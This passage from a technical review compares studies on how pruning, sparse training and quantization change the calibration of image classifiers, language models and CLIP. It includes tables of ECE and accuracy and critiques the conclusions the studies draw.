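| Three-layer network, MNIST | 8,841,000 | 9.1% | 17,094 | 9.7% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 1,689,080 | 18.7% | 19,647 | 13.0% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 23,725,050 | 13.7% | 57,356 | 12.9% |

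On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, pruning helped the worst networks most and did not help the largest one. The original networks varied in size by a factor of about 200, but their best pruned versions varied by a factor of only about 3.5. Arora and colleagues take this to mean that a task needs a certain number of weights, whatever the size of the starting network. They chose the best version by its error on the test set, so the reported errors are slightly too low.

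No theory yet explains why pruning reverses the rise in error. One clue is that the large original networks fit all their training labels, including the wrong ones, while the best pruned versions did not.

### Calibration on true and noisy labels

Arora and colleagues then measured the calibration of the best pruned networks and of the originals, using the true test labels and, separately, test labels with added noise.

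| Network | Labels in the test set | ECE of original | ECE of best pruned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer network, MNIST | True | 0.052 | 0.114 |
| Two-layer network, MNIST | Noisy | 0.207 | 0.075 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | True | 0.101 | 0.122 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Noisy | 0.254 | 0.053 |

On the true labels, the original networks were overconfident and the pruned networks were underconfident. The pruned networks also had higher ECE, so they were worse calibrated despite being less overconfident. On the noisy labels, the pruned networks were close to calibrated and the originals were badly overconfident.

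Arithmetic explains most of this. If 20% of the labels are shuffled among ten equally common classes, about 2% land on the right class by chance, so 82% of all labels are correct. A network that had learned the task and the rate of wrong labels perfectly would give the true class a probability of 0.82. Its ECE would be 0 on noisy test labels, where it would be right 82% of the time, but 0.18 on true labels, where it would always be right and therefore underconfident. The best pruned networks resemble this ideal network.

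Changing the test labels changes a network's measured accuracy but not its confidence. For a network that is 87% accurate on the true labels, the same amount of noise lowers measured accuracy by about 15 points. The ECE of the overconfident original networks rose by almost exactly that much, from 0.101 to 0.254 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.052 to 0.207 on MNIST.

The true labels matter to someone who uses the network. If a hospital passes low-confidence scans to a doctor, an underconfident network would pass on too many, while an overconfident one would fail to pass on some that it got wrong. Pruning therefore made the calibration error safer here, although it did not reduce it.

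Arora and colleagues also followed the ECE of one network on each data set through all the rounds of pruning. It rose slightly at first and then dropped sharply. With noisy labels, ECE was lowest near the network with the lowest test error. With true labels, it was lowest at a sparsity where test error was high, possibly because a network that goes from overconfident to underconfident as it loses weights must pass close to calibration on the way. Choosing the sparsity by test error would therefore miss the best calibration on true labels.

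Their synthetic tasks give cleaner evidence because they could calculate the true probability of each class at every point. They drew points with 100 coordinates from overlapping clusters in two classes. They shuffled 5% of the training labels in a task where one straight boundary separates the classes, and 25% in a harder task, XOR, that needs two. The best pruned networks were nearly perfectly calibrated on both tasks, and the best small dense networks were about as well calibrated. On the easier task, the large original network was so overconfident near the boundary that some of its probabilities were off by about 0.45.

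The shuffled labels may explain the underconfidence, but iterative pruning can improve calibration without them. In *Bayesian Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Kuhn, Weyrauch and colleagues (2026) pruned image classifiers on CIFAR-10 over 20 rounds, until about 1.2% of the weights were left. They studied ordinary networks and Bayesian ones, which hold a probability distribution for each weight and average the predictions of several random draws. At high sparsity, calibration error fell in ResNet-18 and in ViT-tiny, a small Vision Transformer, and stayed flat in VGG11. But accuracy declined at the highest sparsities, and the calibration measure counts every confidence bin equally, however few predictions it holds, so the result is weaker evidence of better calibration than a lower ECE at unchanged accuracy would be.

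### Training a sparse network from the start

Lei and colleagues studied RigL, a popular sparse training method that starts with a random sparse network. At regular intervals, it removes the smallest weights and adds the same number of new connections where the gradient is largest, since new weights there would reduce the training loss fastest.

They first trained ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 at many sparsities. Reliability diagrams showed that the network at 95% sparsity was more overconfident than the dense one. Up to 95% sparsity, accuracy stayed close to the dense network's while ECE rose. Beyond 95%, accuracy dropped sharply, while ECE fell and then rose again at the most extreme sparsities. ECE therefore peaked at about the highest sparsity that still keeps accuracy, which is the one a developer would choose.

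Lei and colleagues explain the curve by what the network can learn at each sparsity. At 99.9%, it has too few weights to learn the task. With somewhat more weights, it behaves like a shallow network, which learns simple patterns and is fairly well calibrated. Near 95%, it can fit complicated patterns, but the missing connections restrict how training can adjust the weights, so training ends at poor values. The dense network does not have that restriction but is still overconfident, as large networks ordinarily are. This explanation fits the curve, but they did not test it against alternatives.

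The pattern also did not appear in their smaller network, the 22-layer Wide-ResNet-22-2. The table gives ECE on CIFAR-10 for this network and the much larger ResNet-50. Lei and colleagues propose CigL as a remedy.

| Sparsity | ResNet-50, RigL | ResNet-50, CigL | Wide-ResNet-22-2, RigL | Wide-ResNet-22-2, CigL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.0423 | 0.0356 | 0.0319 | 0.0178 |
| 90% | 0.0441 | 0.0361 | 0.0272 | 0.0159 |
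| 95% | 0.0504 | 0.0385 | 0.0235 | 0.0131 |
| 99% | 0.0571 | 0.0298 | 0.0150 | 0.0101 |

With RigL, increasing sparsity raised the ECE of ResNet-50 but halved that of Wide-ResNet-22-2. Both changes were much larger than the variation between the three runs. Wide-ResNet-22-2 also became much less accurate over the same range, falling from 93.1% to 83.8%. The paper's claim that sparse training worsens overconfidence is therefore too broad, though it holds for ResNet-50 at sparsities where the network remains accurate.

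### A remedy for sparse training

CigL ("the calibrated rigged lottery") chooses connections the way RigL does, but at every training step it also temporarily switches off a random share of the remaining weights, such as 10%. In a network with a million possible connections and 95% sparsity, 50,000 weights remain, and about 5,000 of them are off at any step. As a result, training tries more combinations of weights than it does under RigL.

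Near the end of training, CigL saves the weights once per epoch, counting switched-off weights as zero, and averages these snapshots into one network. If a weight is 0.5 in nine snapshots and off in the tenth, its average is 0.45. The finished network is as sparse as RigL's and runs about as fast.

Lei and colleagues prove that this procedure approximates Bayesian inference in a deep Gaussian process, a probabilistic model that covers many possible functions instead of just one. Bayesian averaging often improves calibration, so CigL might be expected to improve it too. The proof does not guarantee a lower ECE, however, so the evidence for better calibration has to come from experiments.

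In those experiments, CigL had a lower ECE than RigL in all eight comparisons in the table. The reductions ranged from 16% to 48%, with the largest for ResNet-50 at 99% sparsity. CigL also had higher accuracy. On CIFAR-100 at 80% sparsity, ResNet-50 reached 76.8% with CigL and 72.1% with RigL. On ImageNet at 80% and 90% sparsity, CigL lowered ECE and left accuracy about the same.

Both the random switching and the averaged network contribute to CigL's results. When Lei and colleagues left out the random switching, accuracy still improved over RigL, but ECE fell less. When they replaced the averaged network with an average of the saved networks' predictions, ECE rose and accuracy fell at 95% and 99% sparsity. CigL usually had a lower ECE than RigL combined with temperature scaling, label smoothing or mixup, which trains on blends of pairs of images.

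Monte Carlo dropout, which averages predictions over many random deletions of weights, had lower ECE than CigL at some sparsities. Added to RigL, it gave ResNet-50 an ECE of 0.0121 at 95% sparsity, compared with 0.0385 for CigL. However, it lowered accuracy from 93.2% to 92.9% and needs several passes through the network for each prediction. At 99% sparsity, it was poorly calibrated on Wide-ResNet-22-2, with an ECE of 0.1502. CigL's ECE is more consistent across sparsities, though not always the lowest.

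### What separates the results

| Study | How the network became sparse | Sparsity | Effect on calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitra and colleagues | Pruned after training, then 40 more epochs | Up to 70% | Better with weight pruning; mostly better or similar with filters and channels |
| Mantowksy and colleagues | Filters removed after training | Up to 80% | Better with HRank; worse with two other methods from 25% |
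| Arora and colleagues | Iterative pruning, 20% of labels shuffled | 87% to 99.8% for the best networks | From overconfident to underconfident; ECE higher on true labels, lower on noisy ones |
| Kuhn and colleagues | Iterative pruning, ordinary labels | Up to 98.8% | Better at high sparsity, or unchanged |
| Lei and colleagues | Sparse from the start | Up to 99.9% | Worse for ResNet-50 up to 95%; ECE fell with sparsity in a smaller network |

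Some of the conflict disappears when the results are compared at matching sparsities. In both Arora et al. and Lei et al., ECE rises as a large network loses its first weights, then falls with further pruning. The results differ in how accuracy changes as ECE falls. With shuffled labels, the network becomes more accurate once it can no longer fit the wrong labels, so its lowest test error comes after the peak in ECE. With ordinary labels, accuracy only drops, so a developer who wants to preserve accuracy stops pruning at the peak.

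The same sparsity also leaves different numbers of weights in different networks. ResNet-50 at 95% sparsity still has more than a million weights, about as many as a dense Wide-ResNet-22-2. The smaller network's ECE may already have peaked by 80% sparsity, which would explain why it only fell at higher sparsity.

Arora and colleagues noted that their results conflict with a 2023 paper by Hongru Yang and co-workers, who found a pruned ResNet-50 overconfident on CIFAR-100. They suggest the results differ because Yang's group did not retrain from the starting weights or use shuffled labels, but neither group varied these factors one at a time. Lei and colleagues also found overconfidence with ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, so both findings may partly reflect that combination of network and data set.

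### Why pruning might lower confidence

One explanation is that a pruned network has too little capacity to memorize noise. If it cannot fit every training label, it never reaches the stage Guo and colleagues described, where the network can reduce the loss further only by becoming more confident. The synthetic tasks from Arora and colleagues come closest to isolating this cause, because small dense networks and pruned networks were about equally well calibrated on the same data. This suggests that the number of weights matters, and that pruning is one way to reduce it. But these were two-class problems with deliberately wrong labels, and each task had a single noise level. Repeating the experiment with no shuffled labels, and with several amounts of noise, would test the explanation.

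Pruning could also shrink the logits, and so lower confidence, because each unit sums fewer terms. In the model that Khan and Tiwari studied, though, zeroing weights barely shrank the margins. Neither Mitra and colleagues nor Arora and colleagues tracked the scale of the logits when they measured confidence, and retraining can change that scale again. If shrinkage were the only effect, temperature scaling would fully correct a pruned network's calibration. In sparse training, CigL usually beat RigL with temperature scaling, which suggests that a change of scale is not the only problem.

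Retraining itself may act as regularization, keeping the network from fitting its training data too closely. This could explain the results of Mitra and colleagues, whose pruned networks had extra training. Giving the dense network the same 40 epochs would show how much of the improvement comes from the extra training. Extra epochs explain much less in iterative pruning, because each round restarts from early weights and the final network trains for about as long as the original. The underconfidence that Arora and colleagues found must have another cause, most likely the shuffled labels.

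No experiment here isolates any of the three causes on real images. But the comparison of HRank with L1-norm pruning shows that the amount of compression cannot be the only cause, since the same network at the same compression became better calibrated with one method and worse with the other.

### Pruned language models

Developers seldom retrain a large language model after pruning it, so the results on iterative pruning and sparse training don't directly apply. The closest comparison is pruning an already trained image classifier, but those networks usually get some more training afterward.

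In *Calibration-Preserving Pruning*, Shihab, Habib and Mondal (2026) pruned language models with two one-step methods, Wanda and SparseGPT. They mainly measured how many candidate answers a system must return to include the right one 90% of the time. For RoBERTa-base, which sorted texts into 14 categories, removing the smallest 50% of weights cut accuracy from 96.3% to 93.4% and raised the average number of candidates from 1.43 to 2.31. The pruned model had become worse at separating the right category from the others, but this does not show whether it was overconfident.

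The same paper states that damage to reliability can rise and fall as sparsity increases, citing Zheng, Ma and others (2025). The title of that work concerns language models that forget earlier tasks during continual learning, so it is weak support for a claim about pruning. The ECE curves for image classifiers are better evidence. The paper also cites Kuhn and colleagues on calibration as a by-product of sparsity, but that study covers only image classifiers.

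The direct evidence on confidence comes from Khan and Tiwari. Deleting layers made their model severely underconfident, while zeroing scattered weights mostly added noise. If that noise acts as it does in the two-class example, models pruned this way would tend to be overconfident on hard benchmarks, where margins are small, but not on easy ones. Measuring one such model's signed gap on both kinds of benchmark would test this.

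### Is a small dense network the right comparison?

The original network is the right comparison for a developer who already has a large network and wants to know how pruning will change its confidence. But comparing the two is a poor way to isolate the effect of pruning, because the pruned network is also smaller. Minderer and colleagues found that within most families of image models, the larger ones had a somewhat higher ECE, so a small network might be better calibrated even without pruning.

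A small dense network can be matched to a pruned one by number of weights, accuracy or memory. Arora and colleagues found that their best pruned networks had fewer weights than the best small dense ones. A dense network with the same number of weights as the pruned one would probably be less accurate, which affects ECE, while one of equal accuracy would be larger. Matching memory gives a third comparison, because a sparse format also stores each weight's position, so 100,000 scattered weights take more space than 100,000 in a dense network.

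The results from Lei and colleagues allow a rough comparison at equal size. By their standard layer sizes, ResNet-50 has about 23.5 million weights for CIFAR-10 and Wide-ResNet-22-2 about 1.1 million, so ResNet-50 at 99% sparsity and Wide-ResNet-22-2 at 80% sparsity both keep a little over 0.2 million. With RigL, the sparse ResNet-50 had an accuracy of 91.3% and an ECE of 0.057, while the sparse Wide-ResNet-22-2 had 93.1% and 0.032. Starting with the smaller network therefore gave better accuracy and calibration. However, the two architectures differ in more than size, and neither network is dense. Training a dense network with 0.2 million weights on the same images would show whether sparsity itself adds overconfidence.

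## Do quantized models stay calibrated?

Rounding a model's weights changes its logits, and answers with small margins are the most likely to change. Calibration worsens only if the gap between confidence and accuracy widens as a result. 8-bit language models are mostly about as well calibrated as their originals, while results at 4 bits vary by model and task. The few measurements at 3 bits come from small models, one of which had chance-level accuracy with 77% confidence.

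### The first detailed study

Proskurina, Brun and colleagues (2024), in *When Quantization Affects Confidence of Large Language Models?*, compared 13 language models with their 4-bit versions. The models came from the BLOOM, OPT, Mistral and LLaMA families and had between 125 million and 13 billion parameters. The six tasks tested common sense and reading. In HellaSwag, for example, a model chooses the most plausible ending for a short description.

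Proskurina and colleagues quantized the models with GPTQ, a widely used post-training method. Plain rounding moves each weight separately to the nearest allowed value. GPTQ rounds a layer's weights in sequence and adjusts the remaining ones to offset the rounding error. Suppose a unit receives two inputs that are nearly always equal, both weights are 0.30, and the allowed values are 0.125 apart. Plain rounding turns both weights into 0.25, so their sum falls from 0.60 to 0.50. GPTQ rounds the first to 0.25, raises the second to 0.35 to compensate, and then rounds it to 0.375, giving a much closer sum of 0.625. GPTQ needs a fitting sample to estimate which inputs tend to occur together, and the study used 128 passages of web text.

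The largest reported damage was to LLaMA-7B on HellaSwag. Its average confidence in the true ending fell from 56.8% to 53.7%, and its calibration error rose by about 4 points from 37.8%. Confidence in the true ending also fell in the other three models with about 7 billion parameters, by 0.6 to 1.4 points. All four drops were statistically significant.

Proskurina and colleagues then sorted the HellaSwag predictions of the BLOOM and OPT models by their confidence before quantization. Predictions with low original confidence changed most, as one would expect from the mathematics of margins. Larger models also generally changed less, as measured by the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. LLaMA-7B was the exception, with a larger distance than other models of its size.

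### Confidence stayed high while accuracy fell

Proskurina and colleagues concluded that quantized models become less confident in both right and wrong answers. Their HellaSwag results support a narrower claim.

| Model | Accuracy before | Mean confidence, before → after | Confidence in the true answer, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-7.1B | 46.5% | 96.26% → 96.30% | 46.2% → 45.2% |
| OPT-6.7B | 50.5% | 96.51% → 96.50% | 50.4% → 49.8% |
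| Mistral-7B | 61.3% | 96.85% → 96.89% | 61.1% → 59.7% |
| LLaMA-7B | 56.9% | 96.80% → 96.48% | 56.8% → 53.7% |

Mean confidence, the quantity that calibration depends on, barely changed. It rose slightly in BLOOM and Mistral and fell by 0.3 points in LLaMA. Mistral became slightly more confident in its wrong answers. Confidence in the true answer was the only measure that fell in every model.

Confidence in the true answer is a different measure because it includes questions on which the model chose something else. Before quantization, it was within 0.3 points of each model's accuracy. This is expected when a model puts nearly all its probability on one ending, because the true ending then gets almost everything when the model is right and almost nothing when it is wrong. The 3.1-point drop in LLaMA therefore probably means that about 3% more of its answers were wrong. LLaMA's calibration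 got worse mainly because its accuracy fell while its confidence in its chosen answers stayed nearly the same.

The 96% confidence is partly due to how Proskurina and colleagues computed it. They multiplied the probabilities of all the tokens in each ending, so small differences per token become large over a long ending. Suppose one of two 20-token endings is more likely by a factor of $e^{0.2}$, or about 1.22, at every token. Their total log-probabilities differ by 4, which gives the better ending a confidence of 0.98. Averaging over the tokens first would give a difference of 0.2 and a confidence of 0.55. The same model can look extremely overconfident or hesitant depending on this choice, so the 37.8% calibration error on HellaSwag can't be compared with values from studies that average.

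Calibration error rose in some cases and fell in others, as the table below shows, although Proskurina and colleagues describe a general trend in which quantization amplifies existing calibration error. They used ECE or ACE depending on the task, so only changes within the same task are comparable.

| Model | Task | Calibration error before | Change after 4-bit GPTQ, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
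| LLaMA-7B | HellaSwag | 37.8% | +4.1 |
| Mistral-7B | OpenBookQA | 45.2% | +2.1 |
| BLOOM-560M | ARC Easy | 29.1% | +1.1 |
| BLOOM-560M | BoolQ | 26.9% | −2.9 |
| OPT-125M | BoolQ | 30.1% | −3.5 |

OpenBookQA and ARC Easy are science questions, and BoolQ asks yes-or-no questions about a passage. OpenBookQA has only 500 test questions, so 2 points is about ten answers. The improvements on BoolQ are nearly as large as the worst decline on HellaSwag, and they come from the two smallest models of their families.

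### Later language models

Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, tested five newer models of about 3 to 7 billion parameters on five tasks. They used two formats from the bitsandbytes library. LLM.int8() rounds both weights and activations to 8 bits, while NF4 rounds only the weights, to 4 bits, and computes at 16 bits.

Quantization raised ACE in some cases and lowered it in others. At 4 bits, Llama-2-7B's calibration got worse on some tasks and better on others, while Phi-2's stayed about the same or improved. At 8 bits, Llama-2-7B's calibration improved throughout, and Phi-2's changed erratically. Calibration stayed the same or got worse at lower precision for the two Qwen2.5 models, but tended to improve for Mistral-7B. Singh and Sajjad judged the overall effect minor.

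Quantizing to 8 bits can harm a model more than quantizing to 4 bits, as happened with Phi-2. Its 8-bit version lost 17% of accuracy on film reviews and 5% on PIQA, a test of physical common sense. One possible cause is that the 8-bit format rounds the activations, while the 4-bit format does not.

Lower confidence doesn't necessarily harm calibration, because accuracy can fall by a similar amount. On a test of toxic comments, 4-bit Llama-2-7B lost 14% of its accuracy and 13% of its confidence. If both figures are percentage points, the gap between accuracy and confidence changed by only about one point.

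Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, tested 80 models on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam of about 12,000 questions. They included Qwen3 models quantized in two ways. FP8 stores numbers as 8-bit floating-point values. AWQ, usually run at 4 bits, scales the weights to protect those that meet large activations. They measured confidence in three ways: from the probabilities of the tokens in the response, from a number the model stated, and from hedging words such as "probably", which a second language model converted into a number.

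| Qwen3 model | Accuracy | ECE, token probabilities | ECE, stated number | ECE, hedging words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, original | 0.248 | 0.579 | 0.663 | 0.356 |
| 0.6B, FP8 | 0.250 | 0.583 | 0.635 | 0.369 |
| 1.7B, original | 0.399 | 0.539 | 0.499 | 0.337 |
| 1.7B, FP8 | 0.395 | 0.540 | 0.472 | 0.341 |
| 14B, original | 0.632 | 0.292 | 0.266 | 0.247 |
| 14B, FP8 | 0.630 | 0.291 | 0.269 | 0.245 |
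| 14B, AWQ | 0.615 | 0.319 | 0.273 | 0.249 |
| 32B, original | 0.697 | 0.149 | 0.228 | 0.218 |
| 32B, AWQ | 0.711 | 0.135 | 0.232 | 0.217 |

Tao and colleagues describe the effect of quantization as a slight degradation, typically within 5% and more noticeable in smaller models. With FP8, the two smallest models did change the most, but the largest changes were improvements in the calibration of stated confidence. FP8 changed the ECE of token probabilities by at most 0.004 at any model size. By comparison, switching the 14B model to its reasoning mode, in which it works through a problem at length before answering, cut the same ECE from 0.292 to 0.090.

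AWQ had a larger effect on token probabilities, and ECE changed in the opposite direction to accuracy. The 14B model lost 1.7 points of accuracy and its ECE rose by 0.027, while the 32B model gained 1.4 points and its ECE fell by 0.014. This would happen if the models were overconfident and their average confidence stayed about the same.

Tao and colleagues also measured confidence as the agreement among ten sampled answers. After FP8 rounding, the ECE of this measure fell by 0.006 to 0.023 at all five model sizes they tested. Rounding may have made the samples disagree slightly more, which would lower confidence in a family whose agreement was already too high.

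The results for the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, are the least certain. Tao and colleagues discarded responses from which they could not extract an answer and a confidence, which removed up to 5,000 of this model's 12,032 responses. The original model and a quantized copy may lose different questions this way, so their ECEs can be computed on different sets of questions.

### How much of the change is measurement error?

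Most of these changes are a few hundredths or less, so it matters how large a change could arise without any real loss of calibration. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) examined this in eight models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. It compared each model at 16 bits with its LLM.int8() and NF4 versions on five question sets, for a total of 80 ECE comparisons.

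The change was distinguishable from zero in 11 of the 80 comparisons, where chance alone would produce about 4. ECE improved in six of the 11 and worsened in five. Since failing to detect a change does not show that there was none, Abbas and colleagues also tested whether each change was small enough to ignore. They could conclude that ECE had changed by less than 0.02 in 48 comparisons and by less than 0.03 in 68. Running the same configuration twice gave ECEs that differed by 0.0035 on average.

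Calibration worsened most in two cases, both on BoolQ and both because the model shifted towards answering "No". SmolLM2-135M, the smallest model, was barely better than chance at separating "Yes" questions from "No" questions at any precision. The AUROC of its probability of "Yes" was 0.52 at 16 bits and 0.55 at 4 bits. It answered "Yes" to 58% of questions at 16 bits, close to the true share of 62%, but to only 19% at 4 bits, and its ECE rose by 0.154.

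To test how much of this was bias, Abbas and colleagues added the same constant to the log-odds of "Yes" on every question. For example, if quantization had lowered all the log-odds by 1, a 0.60 probability of "Yes" would have become 0.36, and adding 1 would restore it. They fitted the constant on half of the questions and applied it to the other half. With the constant added, both models had a lower ECE than at 16 bits, by 0.031 for SmolLM2-135M and 0.008 for Llama-3.2-1B. Without it, Llama-3.2-1B's ECE was 0.037 higher than at 16 bits.

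The shift still matters to anyone who uses the 4-bit model as it is, because its answers did lean towards "No". But this is a different fault from a general rise in overconfidence, and temperature scaling would not remove it, because temperature scaling doesn't change the model's answers.

The way questions are grouped into batches for processing also affects the result. In the six models that Abbas and colleagues tested, rearranging the batches with LLM.int8() changed 0.8% to 6.4% of the answers, which is 57% to 119% as many as quantization itself changed. In the 16-bit and NF4 versions, it changed at most 0.6%. Two evaluations of the same 8-bit model can therefore give different answers, and somewhat different ECEs, if the questions arrive in a different order.

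The method used to score multiple-choice questions can reverse the effect of quantization on accuracy, which also affects ECE because ECE is calculated from accuracy. On a test of choosing a correct answer over an invented one, 4-bit SmolLM2-1.7B was 9.8 points more accurate than the original when Abbas and colleagues scored each answer by its average token probability, but 13.6 points less accurate when they listed the options and compared the probabilities of the letters A and B. The 4-bit models preferred the first option more strongly than their originals in some cases and less strongly in others.

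Abbas and colleagues studied only models under 2 billion parameters, so their error estimates don't directly apply to larger ones. But their results are a reason to be cautious about any single change of one or two points, including most of those that Proskurina and colleagues reported.

### Below 4 bits

At lower precision, the loss of calibration is too large to be measurement error. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) tested two small local models, with 0.6 billion and 1.7 billion parameters, at precisions from 16 bits down to 3. It quantized them by plain rounding and took confidence from the probabilities of the option letters. The table shows the results for the 0.6-billion-parameter model. Its last column gives the ECE after averaging the model's probabilities over four orderings of the same options.

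| Bits per weight | Mean confidence | Accuracy | ECE, one ordering | ECE, four orderings averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.182 | 0.032 |
| 8 | 0.670 | 0.487 | 0.183 | 0.020 |
| 6 | 0.679 | 0.512 | 0.167 | 0.033 |
| 4 | 0.683 | 0.351 | 0.332 | 0.087 |
| 3 | 0.767 | 0.254 | 0.514 | 0.054 |

Quantizing the model down to 6 bits had almost no effect. At 4 bits it lost 14 points of accuracy while its confidence stayed the same, so its ECE nearly doubled. At 3 bits its accuracy was about that of guessing among four options, yet its confidence had gone up. The 1.7-billion-parameter model's calibration worsened less, with an ECE of 0.240 at 16 bits and 0.284 at 4 bits.

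At 4 bits, averaging over orderings of the answer options raised accuracy from 0.351 to 0.477 and lowered confidence from 0.683 to 0.391, which left the model underconfident. Much of its confidence under a single ordering had therefore depended on an option's position in the list rather than its content. At 3 bits, averaging also lowered the ECE, to 0.054, but accuracy stayed at 0.260. The ECE was low there because the model's confidence was about as low as its accuracy.

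For larger models, the evidence at 2 and 3 bits is about the quality of next-token predictions. *Saliency-Aware Regularized Quantization Calibration for Large Language Models* (2026), which uses "calibration" to mean fitting the quantizer, reports perplexity, the exponential of the average NLL per token. A perplexity of 5 means that the model typically gave the actual next token a probability of one in five. Quantizing weights to 2 bits with GPTAQ, a relative of GPTQ, raised perplexity from 5.68 to 468 in LLaMA-7B, from 5.09 to 96 in LLaMA-13B and from 4.10 to 33 in LLaMA-30B. Perplexity depends on accuracy as well as calibration, so it can't show on its own whether the damaged models were overconfident.

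In *The Illusion of Equivalency*, Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026) looked for the bit width at which quantization distorts the weights themselves. They quantized four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters to between 8 and 2 bits with llama.cpp, a program for running language models on ordinary computers. From 8 down to 5 bits, the weights in the attention layers, which control how much each token draws on the others, kept nearly the same average, spread and shape. At 3 and 2 bits the average shifted and the spread grew, and these changes were largest in the 3-billion-parameter model.

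Rababah and colleagues also proposed a measure called correctness agreement, the share of questions that both the original and the quantized model answer correctly. If both models have accuracy $\alpha$, this share can be anything from $\max(0, 2\alpha - 1)$ to $\alpha$. For example, two models with 60% accuracy could share all of their correct answers or only a third of them. The researchers found that quantization often changed which questions a model answered correctly, even when accuracy and perplexity held steady. Correctness agreement doesn't measure confidence, so it doesn't show whether calibration improved or worsened.

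### Does confidence still rank the answers?

A quantized model whose overall confidence is too high or too low may still be more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, which is what matters for deciding which answers to check first. Cacioli (2026), in *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models*, tested this by asking Llama-3-8B-Instruct the same 3,000 trivia questions with its weights stored at 16 bits and at roughly 5 bits. Confidence was the average log-probability of the answer's tokens.

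For each of four subjects, Cacioli calculated the AUROC of confidence and the M-ratio, which corrects for difficulty. The M-ratio is meta-d′, a measure of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, divided by d′, a measure of how well the model does the task. A ratio of 1 means that confidence is as informative as expected from the model's performance, and a lower ratio means that it is less informative.

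| Subject | AUROC, 16 bits | AUROC, 5 bits | M-ratio, 16 bits | M-ratio, 5 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arts | 0.680 | 0.710 | 1.542 | 0.606 |
| History | 0.672 | 0.669 | 0.470 | 0.615 |
| Geography | 0.668 | 0.629 | 0.798 | 1.210 |
| Science | 0.643 | 0.619 | 1.436 | 1.352 |

The subjects ranked in the same order by AUROC at both precisions, with arts first and science last. By M-ratio, arts ranked first at 16 bits and last at 5. Cacioli traced the reversal to d′, which was 0.559 for arts at 16 bits and 0.891 at 5 bits, and concluded that AUROC is the safer measure when people test a model in one format and deploy it in another.

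The M-ratio, meta-d′ divided by d′, is unstable when d′ is small, and several d′ values here were below 0.5. In science at 5 bits, meta-d′ was 0.493 and d′ was 0.365, which gives a ratio of 1.35. With the 16-bit d′ of 0.461, the same meta-d′ would have given 1.07. The ratio also seems to vary when precision stays the same. In an earlier test of the same model at 5 bits, on other questions, science had the lowest M-ratio of the four subjects, at 0.788, but here it had the highest. Quantization may therefore explain only part of the change in the subjects' ranking.

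The evidence for a stable AUROC is also thin. It comes from one model and four subjects, and the first- and third-place AUROCs differed by only 0.012 at 16 bits. Some individual AUROCs rose and others fell, by up to 0.039. The result agrees with the Qwen3 measurements, where FP8 changed the AUROC of token probabilities by at most 0.004. At 4 bits, Yang and colleagues found that quantization narrowed the gap in confidence between right and wrong answers, but whether confidence itself rose or fell depended on the task. *Bits or permutations?* found that the AUROC of the small model's confidence was about 0.7 at 8 bits but no better than chance at 3 bits.

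### Vision-language models

Vision-language models such as CLIP can be underconfident before quantization, so they show how quantization affects both underconfidence and overconfidence. To classify a photograph, CLIP converts it into a list of numbers with one network, the image encoder, and converts each class name into another list with a second network, the text encoder. It then computes the similarity between the photograph's list and each name's list, multiplies the similarities by a learned number called the logit scale, and applies softmax.

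A small change in the similarities can therefore cause a large change in confidence. Suppose a photograph has a similarity of 0.30 to "dog" and 0.27 to "wolf", and the logit scale is 100, a typical value for CLIP. The margin is 3 and the confidence is 0.95. If quantization reduces the difference in similarity from 0.03 to 0.02, the margin falls to 2 and the confidence falls to 0.88.

*Less Precise Can Be More Reliable* covers ten such models and 16 quantization methods, half post-training and half based on quantization-aware training. Of 20,160 test runs with 8-bit weights and activations, most were worse calibrated than the original model, but nearly 40% had a lower ECE, and 8.5% were both better calibrated and more accurate.

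The effect of quantization on calibration depended on the images and captions used to train the model. Models trained on carefully selected collections often became better calibrated, while those trained on LAION, a large, noisy collection of web images, became worse, with ECE rising 49%. These results cover only the quantizations that the researchers classed as successful, so they exclude models that broke down.

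The study attributes the improvement to quantization noise dampening overconfidence. This conflicts with its plots of confidence against accuracy, which show that before quantization the models trained on selected data are underconfident and the LAION models are overconfident. Dampening the confidence of an underconfident model would make its calibration worse.

A loss of accuracy would explain the pattern better. If accuracy falls by 3 points and confidence stays the same, a model that was underconfident by 5 points becomes underconfident by 2, and one that was overconfident by 5 points becomes overconfident by 8. Noise can also raise confidence near the decision boundary, with the same effect. Checking this explanation would require each model's mean confidence and accuracy before and after quantization.

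Calibration also depended on which encoders the researchers quantized. If the class names are fixed, a developer can run the text encoder once at full precision and store the results, so only the image encoder needs to be small. If users type in new class names, both encoders have to run each time. With post-training methods, quantizing the text encoder as well raised ECE by 98%. The image and text embeddings then both contain rounding errors, so the logit scale fits their similarities even less well. With quantization-aware training, average ECE was 5% below the original model's.

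Retuning the logit scale corrected much of the miscalibration. The researchers kept the quantized weights fixed and refitted only this parameter on about 1,000 captioned images, which amounts to temperature scaling. The average ECE of the fully quantized models fell to 1.1%, compared with 6.9% for the full-precision originals. The models with the highest ECE after quantization improved most.

That comparison favours the quantized models, because their scale was refitted while the originals kept the scale from their first training. The originals were also miscalibrated, and refitting would probably have lowered their ECE. The result shows that a quantized model can be well calibrated after refitting, but not that it is better calibrated than an original given the same treatment. Refitting on CC3M, a cleaned set of captioned web images, preserved calibration significantly better than refitting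 on the noisier YFCC. Accuracy was about 6.5% below the original's with either set, so refitting corrected the models' confidence but did not recover this loss.

### What predicts the direction of the change?

Most of these results follow from how the signed gap changes:

$$\Delta\,\text{gap} = \Delta\,\text{confidence} - \Delta\,\text{accuracy}$$

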